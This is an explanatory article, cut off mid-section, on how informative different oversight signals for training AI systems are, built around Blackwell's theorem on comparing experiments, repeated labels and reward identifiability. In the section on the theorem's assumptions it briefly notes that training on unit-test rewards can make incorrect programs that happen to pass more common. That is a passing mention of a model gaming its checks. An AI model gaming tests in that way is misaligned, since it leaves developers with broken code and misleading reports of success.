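# Comparing how informative oversight signals are for training AI systems

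## What is an oversight signal, and what does it mean for one to contain another?

An oversight signal is any observation about an AI system's behaviour that people use to judge or train the system. Examples include a test result, a user's thumbs-up and a page of criticism. Developers of language models collect many such signals because they cannot write a formula for most of what they want from a model. Some signals cost far more to collect than others. Since the 1950s, statisticians have had an exact criterion for whether one observation contains all the information in another, and the same question applies to oversight signals.

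### Six signals for one program

Suppose a developer wants a language model to write a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The model writes one that sorts the list and returns the element in the middle. This works for lists of odd length but not for lists of even length, where the function should average the two middle elements. The evaluator is the person or model that produces a signal about this program. The developer could ask an evaluator for any of the following.

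| Signal | What the developer might receive |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | A fail, because one unit test (a small check that runs the function on a known input) uses a list of four numbers |
| Score from 1 to 10 | A 6, from a programmer who read the code |
| Choice between two programs | A preference for this program over one that forgets to sort |
| Demonstration | A correct median function that a programmer wrote from scratch |
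| Mark on each step | "Correct" for the sorting, "incorrect" for picking the element |
| Written review | A sentence explaining that the function mishandles lists of even length |

A single judgement on the finished program, such as the test result, is outcome feedback, while marks on each step are process feedback. A choice between two programs is ordinal feedback, since the developer learns which is better but not by how much. Scores are meant to be cardinal feedback, which also shows how much better one program is.

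Other papers list the signals differently. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) simulates ratings, comparisons and demonstrations for robot-control and driving tasks, and adds corrections (the evaluator improves the system's own attempt), descriptions (the evaluator puts a value on a feature that many attempts share) and preferences between two such features. It doesn't present these six as a complete list. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) also counts actions that nobody intends as feedback. For example, a person who switches a robot off in a panic only wants it to stop, but the robot's designers can treat the act as evidence that whatever the robot was about to do was bad.

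### How a signal becomes training

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one complete run of the system. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each thing the system can do, to represent what its designers want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates these terms with a thermostat. The situation is the temperature of the room, the possible actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. One possible policy is to have the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F. The sequence of temperatures and heater actions over an evening is a trajectory.

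For a language model, the trajectory is usually much shorter, with a prompt followed by a whole answer that counts as one action. A coding agent that edits files, runs tests and tries again has a longer one. The reward function differs more, because the thermostat's designer can write it in one line, but nobody can do that for "a good program", which should be correct, readable and fast enough, in proportions that vary from job to job. So it makes sense to assume that an intended reward function exists in some form in the designers' heads, and to treat every signal as evidence about it. Jeon and colleagues treat even a reward function written by hand as evidence about the intended one.

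Demonstrations are the most direct signal to train on. Supervised learning uses them without a reward function. The developer shows the model the request and the programmer's answer, and adjusts the model's parameters to make that answer more probable, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

Developers use comparisons to train a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer, that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. They adjust it until the answers that evaluators chose tend to get higher numbers than the answers they rejected. During reinforcement learning, the policy then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely, typically with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. OpenAI used this method for its 2022 model InstructGPT, whose recipe became standard. Lambert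 gives the scale as roughly 10,000 examples for the supervised stage, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning.

A developer can use a pass or fail from tests directly as the reward, without a reward model. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes training a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, this way on 10,239 programming problems. The model wrote eight attempts at each problem, and training made an attempt more likely if its result was above the average of the eight and less likely if it was below.

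Other signals need some conversion. Metz and colleagues fitted a reward model to ratings by minimizing the squared difference between its predictions and the ratings. For marks on each step, developers train a process reward model, which predicts the mark at the end of every step. Written reviews have no standard conversion. Lambert places them among the options that researchers have pursued in less detail, which give a richer signal but are more complicated to collect. A signal's original form doesn't determine how a training method will use it. For example, Metz and colleagues trained a reward model on demonstrations by turning them into comparisons, counting each demonstration as preferred to a stretch of random behaviour.

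### A model of human error

Evaluators make mistakes, and any method that learns from them needs some assumption about how. The most common assumption is Boltzmann noise, under which mistakes are more likely the closer two options are in value. Write $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ for the rewards of two programs. The probability that the evaluator prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta r(A)}}{e^{\beta r(A)} + e^{\beta r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

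where $\beta$ stands for how reliable the evaluator is. For pairs, this is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to rank things from the results of pairwise contests. If $A$ is worth one unit more than $B$ and $\beta = 1$, the probability is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, so the evaluator picks the worse program about 27 times in 100. With a gap of a tenth of a unit the choice is almost a coin flip, at 0.52. Only the gap matters: adding 5 to the reward of every program changes none of these probabilities.

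Developers use the same formula to fit a reward model. They look for the scores that make the evaluators' actual choices most probable, which means minimising the sum of $-\log P$ over the comparisons. With $\beta = 1$, a pair adds 0.31 to this sum if the reward model scores the evaluator's choice one unit above the alternative, and 1.31 if it scores that choice one unit below.

Jeon and colleagues showed that the formula applies to more than pairwise comparisons. They describe each kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, with the probability of an option proportional to $e^{\beta r}$. For a comparison, the set is the two programs being compared. For a demonstration, it is every program the programmer could have written, and the denominator sums over all of them. The developer never sees this larger set and has to guess it, and a wrong guess can make the inferred reward wrong.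 As $\beta$ grows without limit, the probability of a mistake goes to zero, and a choice becomes a constraint that the chosen option has at least as high a reward as every other option in the set.

This is a convenient approximation. Lambert lists a preference for long-winded answers among the known biases in comparison data, and an evaluator with this bias errs consistently toward the more long-winded answer, however large the gap in real quality.

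### An experiment is a table

In the statistician David Blackwell's theory, an experiment is a table of probabilities. It has a row for each possible truth and a column for each value the signal can take, and every row adds up to 1. Take the truth to be whether a program is correct, and the signal to be the result of some unit tests. With invented numbers:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Program correct | 0.95 | 0.05 |
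| Program incorrect | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The tests accept 20% of incorrect programs, perhaps because no test uses a list of even length, and reject 5% of correct ones, perhaps because of how the output is formatted. *Rate or Fate?* describes a noisy checker by its pass rates for correct and incorrect programs, here 0.95 and 0.20, and by the gap between them, 0.75. If the gap were zero, the rows would be identical, and the developer would learn nothing about correctness from the result.

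The same checker can have different tables, depending on which truth we choose for the rows. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in automatic checkers, gives an example. Suppose a model reaches the right answer through flawed steps and the checker accepts it. The acceptance is correct if the rows describe whether the answer is right, but it is a false positive if they describe whether the reasoning is valid.

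For oversight signals, the most important decision is which kind of truth the rows represent. They can be the possible qualities of one output, as in the table above, or whole reward functions, one for each thing the designers might want. In the second case, the formula from Jeon and colleagues gives the probabilities.

These choices can reverse a comparison between signals. Suppose the designers care mostly about speed or mostly about readability, and the developer does not know which. Program $A$ is fast and terse, and program $B$ is slow and clear. $A$ is worth one unit more than $B$ if speed matters most, and one unit less if readability does. An evaluator who knows what the designers want, but judges only speed and readability and does not look for bugs, picks $A$ with probability 0.73 in the first case and 0.27 in the second. This choice is decent evidence about the intended reward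 function but no evidence about whether $A$ is correct, because the evaluator would choose the same way if $A$ had a bug. Unit tests on $A$ are good evidence about whether it is correct, but they don't help the developer find out what the designers want, since $A$ is equally likely to pass in either case.

Signals also differ in scale. A flawless score for program $A$ completely establishes $A$'s quality, but gives the intended reward function's value at only a single point. A demonstration may reveal little about $A$ but a good deal about the reward function, because the programmer who wrote it passed over many alternatives. Whether one signal is more informative than another therefore depends on what the developer wants to learn about.

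### When one signal contains another

The easiest case is a score from 1 to 10. Anyone can convert the score to a pass or fail with a fixed rule, such as "pass if the score is 6 or higher", without looking at the program again. The score can't be recovered from the pass or fail, because a pass could have been any score from 6 to 10.

A garbling of a signal is a signal made from it by a rule, possibly a random one, that uses no further knowledge of the truth. For a score, two such rules are "pass 6 and above" and "pass 7 and above, and toss a coin for a 6". Signal $A$ contains signal $B$ when $B$ is a garbling of $A$. Blackwell proved that this is true exactly when $A$ is at least as useful as $B$ for every possible decision, or, as *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts it, "for any objective".

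A table makes the one-way street visible. Here are invented probabilities for the programmer's score, in three bands to save space:

| | 1–5 | 6–8 | 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program correct | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Program incorrect | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

Merging the two upper bands gives a pass with probability 0.90 for a correct program and 0.40 for an incorrect one. A score of 9 or 10 is ten times as likely for a correct program as for an incorrect one, while a pass is only 2.25 times as likely and a fail is less likely. No rule the developer applies to the pass or fail, even a randomized one, can produce a value that is more than 2.25 times as likely for a correct program, so the developer cannot reproduce the score.

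A 1 to 10 score contains a pass or fail derived from that score, but not every pass or fail. Unit tests, for example, are a separate observation. With the numbers above, a fail on the tests is 16 times as likely for an incorrect program as for a correct one, while a score in the lowest band is only 6 times as likely, so no rule can turn the programmer's score into the test result. No rule can turn the test result into the score either, because a pass on the tests is only 4.75 times as likely for a correct program as for an incorrect one, while some scores are 10 times as likely. Neither signal contains the other, and the number of values a signal can take is a poor guide to what it contains. The relation between ratings and comparisons also depends on how evaluators produce them, although it looks as simple as the relation between scores and passes.

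### Which signal to pay for

These differences matter more because signals are expensive. Lambert describes about $500,000 as a smaller contract for human comparisons, says delivery typically takes six weeks, and thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth of this data never makes it into a final model. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose, for example, between collecting many quick comparisons of programs and far fewer careful reviews.

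If one signal contains another and costs no more, it is the better purchase as information, because the developer can always derive the smaller signal from it later. A developer who bought only passes and fails would have to go back to the evaluators to get scores. If the larger signal costs more, its value depends on whether the training method will use the extra information, and often it doesn't. Lambert reports that some early projects had people mark on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred one answer to another, then reduced each mark to a bare choice before training the reward model. In doing so, the developers garbled data they had already paid for. Where neither signal contains the other, as with the programmer's score and the unit tests, the developer cannot choose between them from the tables alone and has to specify what the signal is for.

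## When can one signal replace another for every purpose?

Suppose two people grade the same answer as correct or incorrect. A careful grader is right 90% of the time and a quick grader 70% of the time, on correct and incorrect answers alike. A developer who has only the careful grader's verdict can imitate the quick grader by reversing that verdict with probability 0.25. The imitation is right if the careful grader was right and the developer left the verdict alone, or if the careful grader was wrong and the developer reversed it:

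$$0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.7$$

The developer can imitate the quick verdict by reversing the careful one at random, without knowing the answer, so the careful verdict contains all the information in the quick one. The developer can't imitate the careful verdict from the quick one in the same way, because turning 70% into 90% would take a reversal probability $f$ with $0.7(1-f) + 0.3f = 0.9$. The only solution is $f = -0.5$, and a probability can't be negative.

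Most people would prefer the careful verdict, and by Blackwell's theorem they would be right for every decision, whatever its payoffs. The theorem also implies that if one signal cannot imitate another, the other is strictly better for some decision.

### Blackwell's theorem

Let $A$ and $B$ stand for two signals and also for their tables. A recipe for garbling $A$ is a third table $M$, whose entry $M_{jk}$ is the probability of reporting value $k$ after seeing value $j$. The garbled signal then has the table $AM$, whose entry for truth $i$ and value $k$ is $\sum_j A_{ij}M_{jk}$. For the two graders,

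$$\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.3\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

A rule for acting on a signal can also be written as a table, $D$, which gives the probability of taking each action after seeing each value. The product $BD$ then gives the probability of each action under each truth.

For finitely many truths and values, these three conditions are equivalent:

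1. Garbling: some recipe $M$ gives $AM = B$.
2. Payoffs: for every set of actions, every payoff and every prior (the probabilities the user gives the truths before seeing a signal), the user's best expected payoff with $A$ is at least as high as with $B$.
3. Rules: for every rule $D$ that acts on $B$, some rule $D'$ that acts on $A$ gives the same probability of each action under each truth, so $AD' = BD$.

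Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, took a version of the payoff condition from earlier work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. He showed that garbling always implies this condition, but could prove the converse only for two possible truths. Sherman and Stein proved the converse for finitely many signal values, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof that also covers infinitely many.

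"At least as high" allows ties. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and the developer gains 1 for publishing a correct answer, loses 3 for publishing an incorrect one and gets 0 for discarding an answer. With the careful grader, the developer does best by publishing whatever the grader approves, for an average of $0.5 \times 0.9 - 3 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.30$ per answer. Publishing whatever the quick grader approves would lose an average of 0.10 per answer, so with that grader the developer discards everything and gets 0. If the penalty for publishing an incorrect answer is 1, the careful grader is worth 0.40 per answer and the quick grader 0.20. If the penalty is 20, publishing what either grader approves would lose on average, so the developer discards everything and the graders tie at 0.

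The theorem is about having one signal instead of another, so the contained signal may still be useful to someone who already has the larger one. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) separates these questions because the second depends on how the two signals' errors are related. The two tables are the same whether the graders err independently or the quick grader copies the careful one and garbles a quarter of the verdicts. In the first case, the probability that an answer is correct rises from 0.90 when the careful grader approves it to about 0.95 when both do. In the second, the quick grader's verdict adds no information to the careful grader's.

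### Why the conditions are equivalent

Suppose $AM = B$, and someone who sees $B$ follows a rule $D$. A person who sees $A$ can use the recipe to draw an imitation of $B$ and then apply $D$ to it, which amounts to following the rule $D' = MD$. Then

$$AD' = A(MD) = (AM)D = BD$$

so every action has the same probability under every truth as it had with $B$. This takes us from garbling to rules.

With prior $p$ and payoff $u$, a rule $D$ applied to $B$ has expected payoff $\sum_i p_i \sum_a (BD)_{ia}\,u(a,i)$, which depends on the rule only through the table $BD$. The person with $A$ can produce any such table, including the one with the highest expected payoff, and so can do at least as well as the person with $B$. This proves the easy direction of the theorem.

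The rule condition also implies garbling. Let the actions be the values of $B$, and suppose the person who sees $B$ announces its value. Then $D$ is the identity matrix, so $BD = B$. By the rule condition, some $D'$ gives $AD' = B$, so garbling $A$ with $D'$ produces $B$.

The hard direction is from payoffs to garbling. For any one decision, the payoff condition guarantees that a person with $A$ can do as well as a person with $B$. But the way of doing it might change from one decision to the next, while a garbling is a single recipe that works for all of them. Börgers closes this gap with a game between two players, whom we can call the challenger and the imitator. The challenger treats each value $k$ of $B$ as the name of an action, and chooses a loss $d_{ki}$ between 0 and 1 for that action under each truth $i$. The imitator chooses a recipe $M$ and pays the challenger

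$$\sum_{i,k}\big((AM)_{ik}-B_{ik}\big)\,d_{ki}$$

This is the expected loss, summed over the truths, when the imitation determines the action, minus the same sum when the real $B$ determines it.

If the imitator knew the losses in advance, the payoff condition with equal priors would give it a recipe that keeps this sum at or below zero. The game has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem, so a single recipe $M_0$ keeps the sum at or below zero whatever losses the challenger chooses. If some entry of $AM_0$ were larger than the same entry of $B$, the challenger could set the loss to 1 there and to 0 everywhere else, and would win a positive amount. So no entry of $AM_0$ is larger than its counterpart in $B$. Since every row of both tables adds up to 1, no entry can be smaller either, and $AM_0 = B$.

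### The spread of beliefs

We can also state the theorem in terms of what the user believes after seeing the signal. If half of the answers are correct, the careful grader's verdict moves the developer's belief that an answer is correct from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1. The quick grader's verdict moves it to 0.7 or 0.3. Both pairs average 0.5, but the careful grader's pair is further apart. We can get the careful grader's pair by splitting each belief in the quick grader's pair. For example, 0.7 becomes 0.9 three times in four and 0.1 one time in four, which still averages 0.7.

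Statisticians call the result of such splitting a mean-preserving spread. Signal $A$ contains signal $B$ exactly when the beliefs $A$ produces are a mean-preserving spread of those $B$ produces, starting from any prior that gives every truth some probability. Equivalently, every convex function of the belief (one whose graph never bends downwards) has at least as high an average under $A$ as under $B$.

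Convex functions are relevant because the best available payoff is always a convex function of belief. In the publishing example with a penalty of 3, a developer who believes an answer is correct with probability $p$ expects $4p - 3$ from publishing it and 0 from discarding it. The higher of these two payoffs is 0 up to $p = 0.75$ and rises linearly after that. Beliefs of 0.3 and 0.7 are both below 0.75, so they give an expected payoff of 0, while a belief of 0.9 gives 0.6 and occurs half the time.

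When there are only two possible truths, checking one family of convex functions is enough. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* uses the functions $\max(p - t, 0)$, with the threshold $t$ running from 0 to 1. If the average of this function is at least as high under $A$ as under $B$ for every threshold, $A$ contains $B$.

The check is even shorter when $A$ has only two values, as the careful grader's verdict does. We can split any belief between 0.1 and 0.9 into those two beliefs, so the careful verdict contains every signal about correctness that keeps the developer's belief within that range. A fail on the unit tests from the earlier table lowers the belief to $0.05/(0.05+0.80)$, or about 0.06, which is outside the range. The careful verdict therefore does not contain the tests, even though they are right less often than the careful grader (87.5% of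 the time when half of the programs are correct). The tests do not contain the careful verdict either, because a pass raises the belief to only 0.83. Kim and Obara (2026), in *Weighted Garbling*, call Blackwell's order "quite demanding" because it leaves many pairs of signals unranked.

### Checking larger tables by computer

For bigger tables, a developer can have a computer look for the recipe. The unknowns are the entries of $M$, and the conditions on them are

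$$M_{jk}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_k M_{jk}=1\ \text{ for every } j,\qquad \sum_j A_{ij}M_{jk}=B_{ik}\ \text{ for every } i \text{ and } k$$

All of these are linear, so this is a linear program, and standard software either finds a solution or proves that none exists. Checking whether a score from 1 to 10 contains a rating of one to five stars, with 50 possible truths, takes 50 unknowns and 260 equations, which is tiny for such software.

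The QuantEcon lecture searches slightly differently, by minimising the squared mismatch between $AM$ and $B$. One of its examples fits a pair of graders. The first can answer "correct", "unsure" or "incorrect", with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for a correct answer and the reverse for an incorrect one. The second has to choose a side and is right 75% of the time. The search finds a recipe for turning the first grader's verdicts into the second's, with a mismatch of about $5 \times 10^{-9}$, which is rounding error. The recipe keeps the definite verdicts and replaces "unsure" with a coin toss. The smallest mismatch in the other direction is 0.144, so no recipe exists. Kim and Obara use linear programming for a looser relation, which also lets the developer give unequal weights to the values of $A$. Their program computes the smallest possible value of the largest weight, which is 1 exactly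 when $B$ is an ordinary garbling of $A$.

With three or more truths, intuition is a poor substitute for this check. Liu (2026), in *Blackwell Boundaries*, a preprint from September 2026, contains a pair of tables that shows why. We can read the numbers as the verdicts of an editor and an intern, who each have to say whether an answer needs cutting or expanding, even if its length is right:

| Truth | Editor: cut | Editor: expand | Intern: cut | Intern: expand |
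|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right length | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Too long | 4/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| Too short | 1/5 | 4/5 | 4/15 | 11/15 |

The editor correctly judges 80% of the answers that are too long and 80% of those that are too short, while the intern correctly judges 60% and 73%. Although the editor is more accurate on both, a developer can't reproduce the intern's signal from the editor's verdicts. Both split evenly between "cut" and "expand" on answers of the right length, so a developer imitating the intern has to reverse the editor's "cut" and "expand" verdicts with the same probability. That probability has to be 1/3 to match the intern on answers that are too long, but 1/9 on answers that are too short. The developer can choose reversal probabilities that match the intern on any two of the three kinds of answer, but not on all three, and can't change the probabilities to suit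 each answer without knowing which kind it is.

By Blackwell's theorem, there must then be a decision for which the intern is more useful, and Liu gives one. In terms of the story, the three truths are equally likely, and the developer earns 2 for publishing an answer of the right length, 1 for sending back an answer of the wrong length, and nothing otherwise. The editor says "expand" for half of the answers of the right length and half of the others, so the developer earns 2/3 on average with or without the editor's verdict. The intern says "expand" for 50% of the answers of the right length but 57% of the others, so a developer who sends back the answers marked "expand" and publishes the rest earns 32/45 on average, or about 0.71. When the linear program has no solution, the software's proof of this also gives a payoff table for which $B$ is better, though the developer may never face a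 decision like it.

### What the theorem assumes

To use the theorem, a developer has to know the tables. The reversal probability of 0.25 is correct only if the careful grader is right 90% of the time. If the true figure is 80%, the imitation is right 65% of the time instead of 70%. To estimate a table, the developer needs a sample of answers whose correctness they know by other means. With 200 answers, an estimate of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.02, so the linear program should allow some tolerance in its equations when the tables are estimated. The developer doesn't need the tables when they derive the smaller signal from the larger one, such as a pass from a score.

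An average can also hide the rows that matter. Suppose four answers in five are easy, and the careful grader is right about 98% of easy answers and 58% of hard ones. Its overall accuracy is still 90%. Suppose also that the quick grader is right 70% of the time on both kinds. If the table has separate rows for easy and hard answers, the careful verdict can no longer replace the quick one for every purpose, because the quick grader is the better choice for decisions about hard answers.

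The user must also draw the right inferences from the signal. A grader who is wrong 90% of the time is as informative, in Blackwell's sense, as one who is right 90% of the time, because a user who knows the table can reverse every verdict. A developer who took the usually wrong grader's verdicts at face value would train a reward model to prefer incorrect answers, and would do better with the quick grader.

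The proof also assumes that the person with $A$ can ignore part of the signal, discarding whatever the recipe $M$ removes and acting only on what is left. People can't always do this. A reviewer who has seen who wrote a program may be unable to judge the code as if the name were missing. A training procedure will also use everything in its data that helps it fit, unless a developer adds a step to remove some of it.

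Lastly, measuring the truth must not change it. This assumption holds when grading a fixed set of answers, because the choice of grader doesn't affect whether an answer is correct. It is much less safe in training, where the developer uses the signal to change the policy that will write the next answers. If training rewards programs that pass the unit tests, incorrect programs that happen to pass may become more common, and the 20% in the table will then be too low.

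### Repeated labels

Developers often collect several labels for the same answer. Blackwell proved in 1951 that if $A$ contains $B$, then $n$ independent draws of $A$ contain $n$ independent draws of $B$, for every $n$. He asked whether the converse holds. It does not, because many draws of $A$ may contain the same number of draws of $B$ even when one draw of $A$ does not contain one draw of $B$.

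*From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2019) revisits a simple case from a 2014 paper by Azrieli. Applied to oversight, it compares the careful grader with an expert who declines to answer half the time and is otherwise always right. With one verdict from each, neither can replace the other for every purpose. If an answer is equally likely to be correct or incorrect, a developer guessing which it is will be right 90% of the time with the careful grader and 75% with the expert. But when publishing an incorrect answer carries a penalty of 20, the careful grader is worth nothing and the expert is worth 0.25 per answer.

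Now let each of them give $n$ independent verdicts on the same answer. To imitate the careful grader's verdicts, a developer with the expert's looks for any that is not a refusal. If there is one, the developer knows the truth and can draw $n$ verdicts from the right row of the careful grader's table. If the expert refused every time, which has probability $2^{-n}$, the developer has to make up a run of verdicts without knowing the truth. These blind draws have to fit inside both rows of the careful grader's table for $n$ verdicts. So the imitation works exactly when $2^{-n}$ is no larger than the overlap of the two rows, meaning the sum, over all possible runs, of the smaller of the run's two probabilities. The arithmetic gives:

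| Verdicts from each | Chance that the expert always refuses | Overlap of the careful grader's rows | Do the expert's verdicts contain the careful grader's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.2000 | No |
| 5 | 0.0313 | 0.0171 | No |
| 6 | 0.0156 | 0.0171 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.0078 | 0.0055 | No |
| 8 | 0.0039 | 0.0055 | Yes |
| 9 | 0.0020 | 0.0018 | No |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.0018 | Yes |
| 11 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 | Yes |

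From ten verdicts on, the answer is always yes. In the long run, each further verdict multiplies the expert's figure by 0.5 and the careful grader's by only about 0.6. Before ten verdicts, the answer alternates because of ties. The overlap is twice the chance that a majority vote of the careful grader's verdicts is wrong, and a sixth or eighth verdict can at best turn a majority of one into a tie. Mu and colleagues report another pair for which containment holds at two draws and fails at three.

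Their main theorem gives the general condition for two truths. It uses the Rényi divergences, a family of measures of how different two probability distributions are. For truths 1 and 0 and a number $t > 0$ other than 1, the divergence of signal $A$ is

$$R_t = \frac{1}{t-1}\log \sum_j A_{1j}^{\,t}\,A_{0j}^{\,1-t}$$

At $t = 1$ the limit of this formula is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio in favour of the truth. Large values of $t$ give more weight to rare but strong evidence. The theorem is that $n$ draws of $A$ contain $n$ draws of $B$ for all large enough $n$ exactly when $A$ has the higher divergence at every $t$, whichever truth is taken as truth 1. It requires that no single value of either signal reveals the truth with certainty, and that the two signals differ in the strongest evidence they can give in each direction. Mu and colleagues show that the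 theorem also holds if only the contained signal meets the first requirement, so it covers the expert.

The condition is necessary because each divergence corresponds to the best payoff in some decision. The number of draws, $n$, doesn't appear in the condition because the divergence of $n$ independent draws is $n$ times that of one. Even when neither $A$ nor $B$ contains the other, $A$ combined with a third, independent signal can sometimes contain $B$ combined with that same signal. Mu and colleagues prove that, under the theorem's requirements, such a third signal exists exactly when $A$ has the higher divergences.

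The divergences also determine how many draws of $B$ one draw of $A$ can replace for every purpose in large samples. According to Mu and colleagues, this number is the lowest ratio of $A$'s divergence to $B$'s, over all $t$ and both truths. For the careful and quick graders, it is about 2.6. This ratio comes from the strongest evidence, where a careful verdict multiplies the odds by 9 and a quick one by $7/3$, and $(7/3)^{2.6}$ is about 9. The highest ratio is about 5.9, so it takes about 5.9 quick verdicts to replace one careful verdict for every purpose. If careful verdicts cost less than 2.6 times as much as quick ones, a developer who buys many labels per answer should buy careful ones, whatever the decision. If they cost more than 5.9 times as much, quick ones are better. Between those prices, the better choice depends on the decision.

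These figures hold only if errors are independent, and the errors in repeated labels often aren't. A grader who overlooks a bug on the first reading will probably overlook it on the second, and different graders may all miss the same subtle bug. A hundred labels may then carry little more information than a handful.

They also rely on there being only two truths. For three or more, Mu and colleagues found conditions that a signal must meet to contain another in large samples. These compare averages of products of powers of the likelihood ratios between one truth and all the others, along with the Kullback-Leibler divergence for each pair of truths. They conjectured that these conditions are also sufficient. Liu disputes this in a preprint, using the tables for the editor and the intern as a counterexample. Liu argues that the pair meets all the conditions, but that $n$ of the editor's verdicts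 do not contain $n$ of the intern's for any $n$.

The second claim has a short proof. Suppose the editor says "cut" $m$ times out of $n$. Divide the probability of this run if the answer is too long by its probability if the length is right, and do the same for too short. The two ratios are

$$x = \frac{8^m\,2^{\,n-m}}{5^n},\qquad y = \frac{2^m\,8^{\,n-m}}{5^n}$$

and their product is $(16/25)^n$ whatever $m$ is. All of the editor's possible runs therefore lie on one curve, $xy = (16/25)^n$. If the intern says "cut" every time, the ratios are $(6/5)^n$ and $(8/15)^n$, and this point lies on the same curve. In a garbling, the point for each of the intern's runs would have to be a weighted average of the points for the editor's runs that produce it. The curve bends in such a way that an average of two or more different points on it always lies above it. So the developer could produce the intern's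 unbroken run of "cut" only from runs of the editor's with exactly the same ratios. Setting the ratios equal gives $4^{2m} = 9^n$, which is impossible, since 9 to any positive power is odd and greater than 1, while $4^{2m}$ is either 1 or even.

Proving that the pair meets all the conjectured conditions requires longer inequalities, which Liu reports checking with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. If they hold, the conjecture is false for three truths. The editor would still be the better choice for most practical purposes, since the editor's verdicts separate every pair of truths faster than the intern's do. For any one decision with a fixed list of actions, a large enough batch of the editor's verdicts should do at least as well as the same number of the intern's.

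When the rows of the table are whole reward functions, there are many more than two rows, and there is no simple formula for checking whether 100 labels of one kind contain 100 of another. A developer can still check by running the linear program for that number of labels. If the labels are independent and have two possible values each, only the count of each value matters, so 100 labels amount to a signal with 101 values and the program has 10,201 unknowns. This is manageable, but the probabilities of the most extreme counts are so small that the computer may need extra numerical precision.

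## What can each kind of feedback reveal about the intended reward?

Containment is hard to check when the rows of the table are whole reward functions, but it is much simpler if the developer has unlimited data. A developer who could ask an evaluator each question any number of times would learn the exact probability of each answer. They could then tell any two reward functions apart unless both gave the same probabilities for every question. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions remain indistinguishable under many common kinds of feedback.

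### Groups of reward functions

Let $f(R)$ be everything the developer would learn from unlimited feedback of one kind if $R$ were the intended reward function. It is a list of numbers for exact scores and a list of probabilities for noisy comparisons. Reward functions with the same $f(R)$ form a group, and the ambiguity of the feedback is the set of these groups. The developer can learn from this feedback alone which group contains the intended reward function, but not which member of the group it is.

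A source of feedback $f$ is no more ambiguous than a source $g$ if

$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\ \Rightarrow\ g(R_1)=g(R_2)\quad\text{for all } R_1 \text{ and } R_2$$

In other words, every group of $f$ fits inside a group of $g$.

For signals without noise, this is exactly the Blackwell order. The table of such a signal has a single 1 in each row and zeros elsewhere. If every group of $f$ fits inside a group of $g$, the value of $f$ determines the value of $g$, and looking up $g$ from $f$ is a garbling. Otherwise, some $R_1$ and $R_2$ have identical rows in the table of $f$ but different rows in the table of $g$. A garbling turns identical rows into identical rows, so none can produce $g$ from $f$. With unlimited data, a noisy signal also fits this scheme, because the frequencies of its answers converge to $f(R)$.

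The careful grader and the quick grader from the previous section tie in this order, because unlimited independent verdicts from either would reveal whether an answer is correct. The order does not account for speed, even though one careful verdict is as informative as several quick ones.

The same test also shows whether a source is good enough for a particular use. Let $h(R)$ be what the developer wants to compute from the reward function, such as the set of best policies. In that example, if two reward functions have the same best policies, the developer doesn't need to know which one is intended. The source suffices if every group of $f$ fits inside a group of $h$.

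### Changes that leave the feedback the same

Suppose a coding agent has a draft program. It can submit the draft at once or run some tests, which pass three times in four. If they pass, the agent submits the program, and if they fail, it discards it. The designers' rewards, again invented, are:

| Step | Reward |
|---|---|
| Submit without testing | 4 |
| Run the tests, whatever the result | −1 |
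| Submit after a pass | 10 |
| Discard after a fail | 0 |

$R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for a step in which the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and ends up in situation $s'$. Rewards are discounted by a factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ per step, and the return of a run is the sum of its discounted rewards. Submitting at once has a return of 4. A run in which the tests pass has a return of $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$, and a run in which they fail has a return of −1. Testing therefore has an average return of $0.75 \times 8 - 0.25 \times 1 = 5.75$, so the best policy is to test.

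Skalse and colleagues describe ambiguity by listing the changes to a reward function that would leave the feedback the same.

**Potential shaping.** Pick a number $\Phi(s)$ for each situation, with zero for situations where the run is over, and set

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

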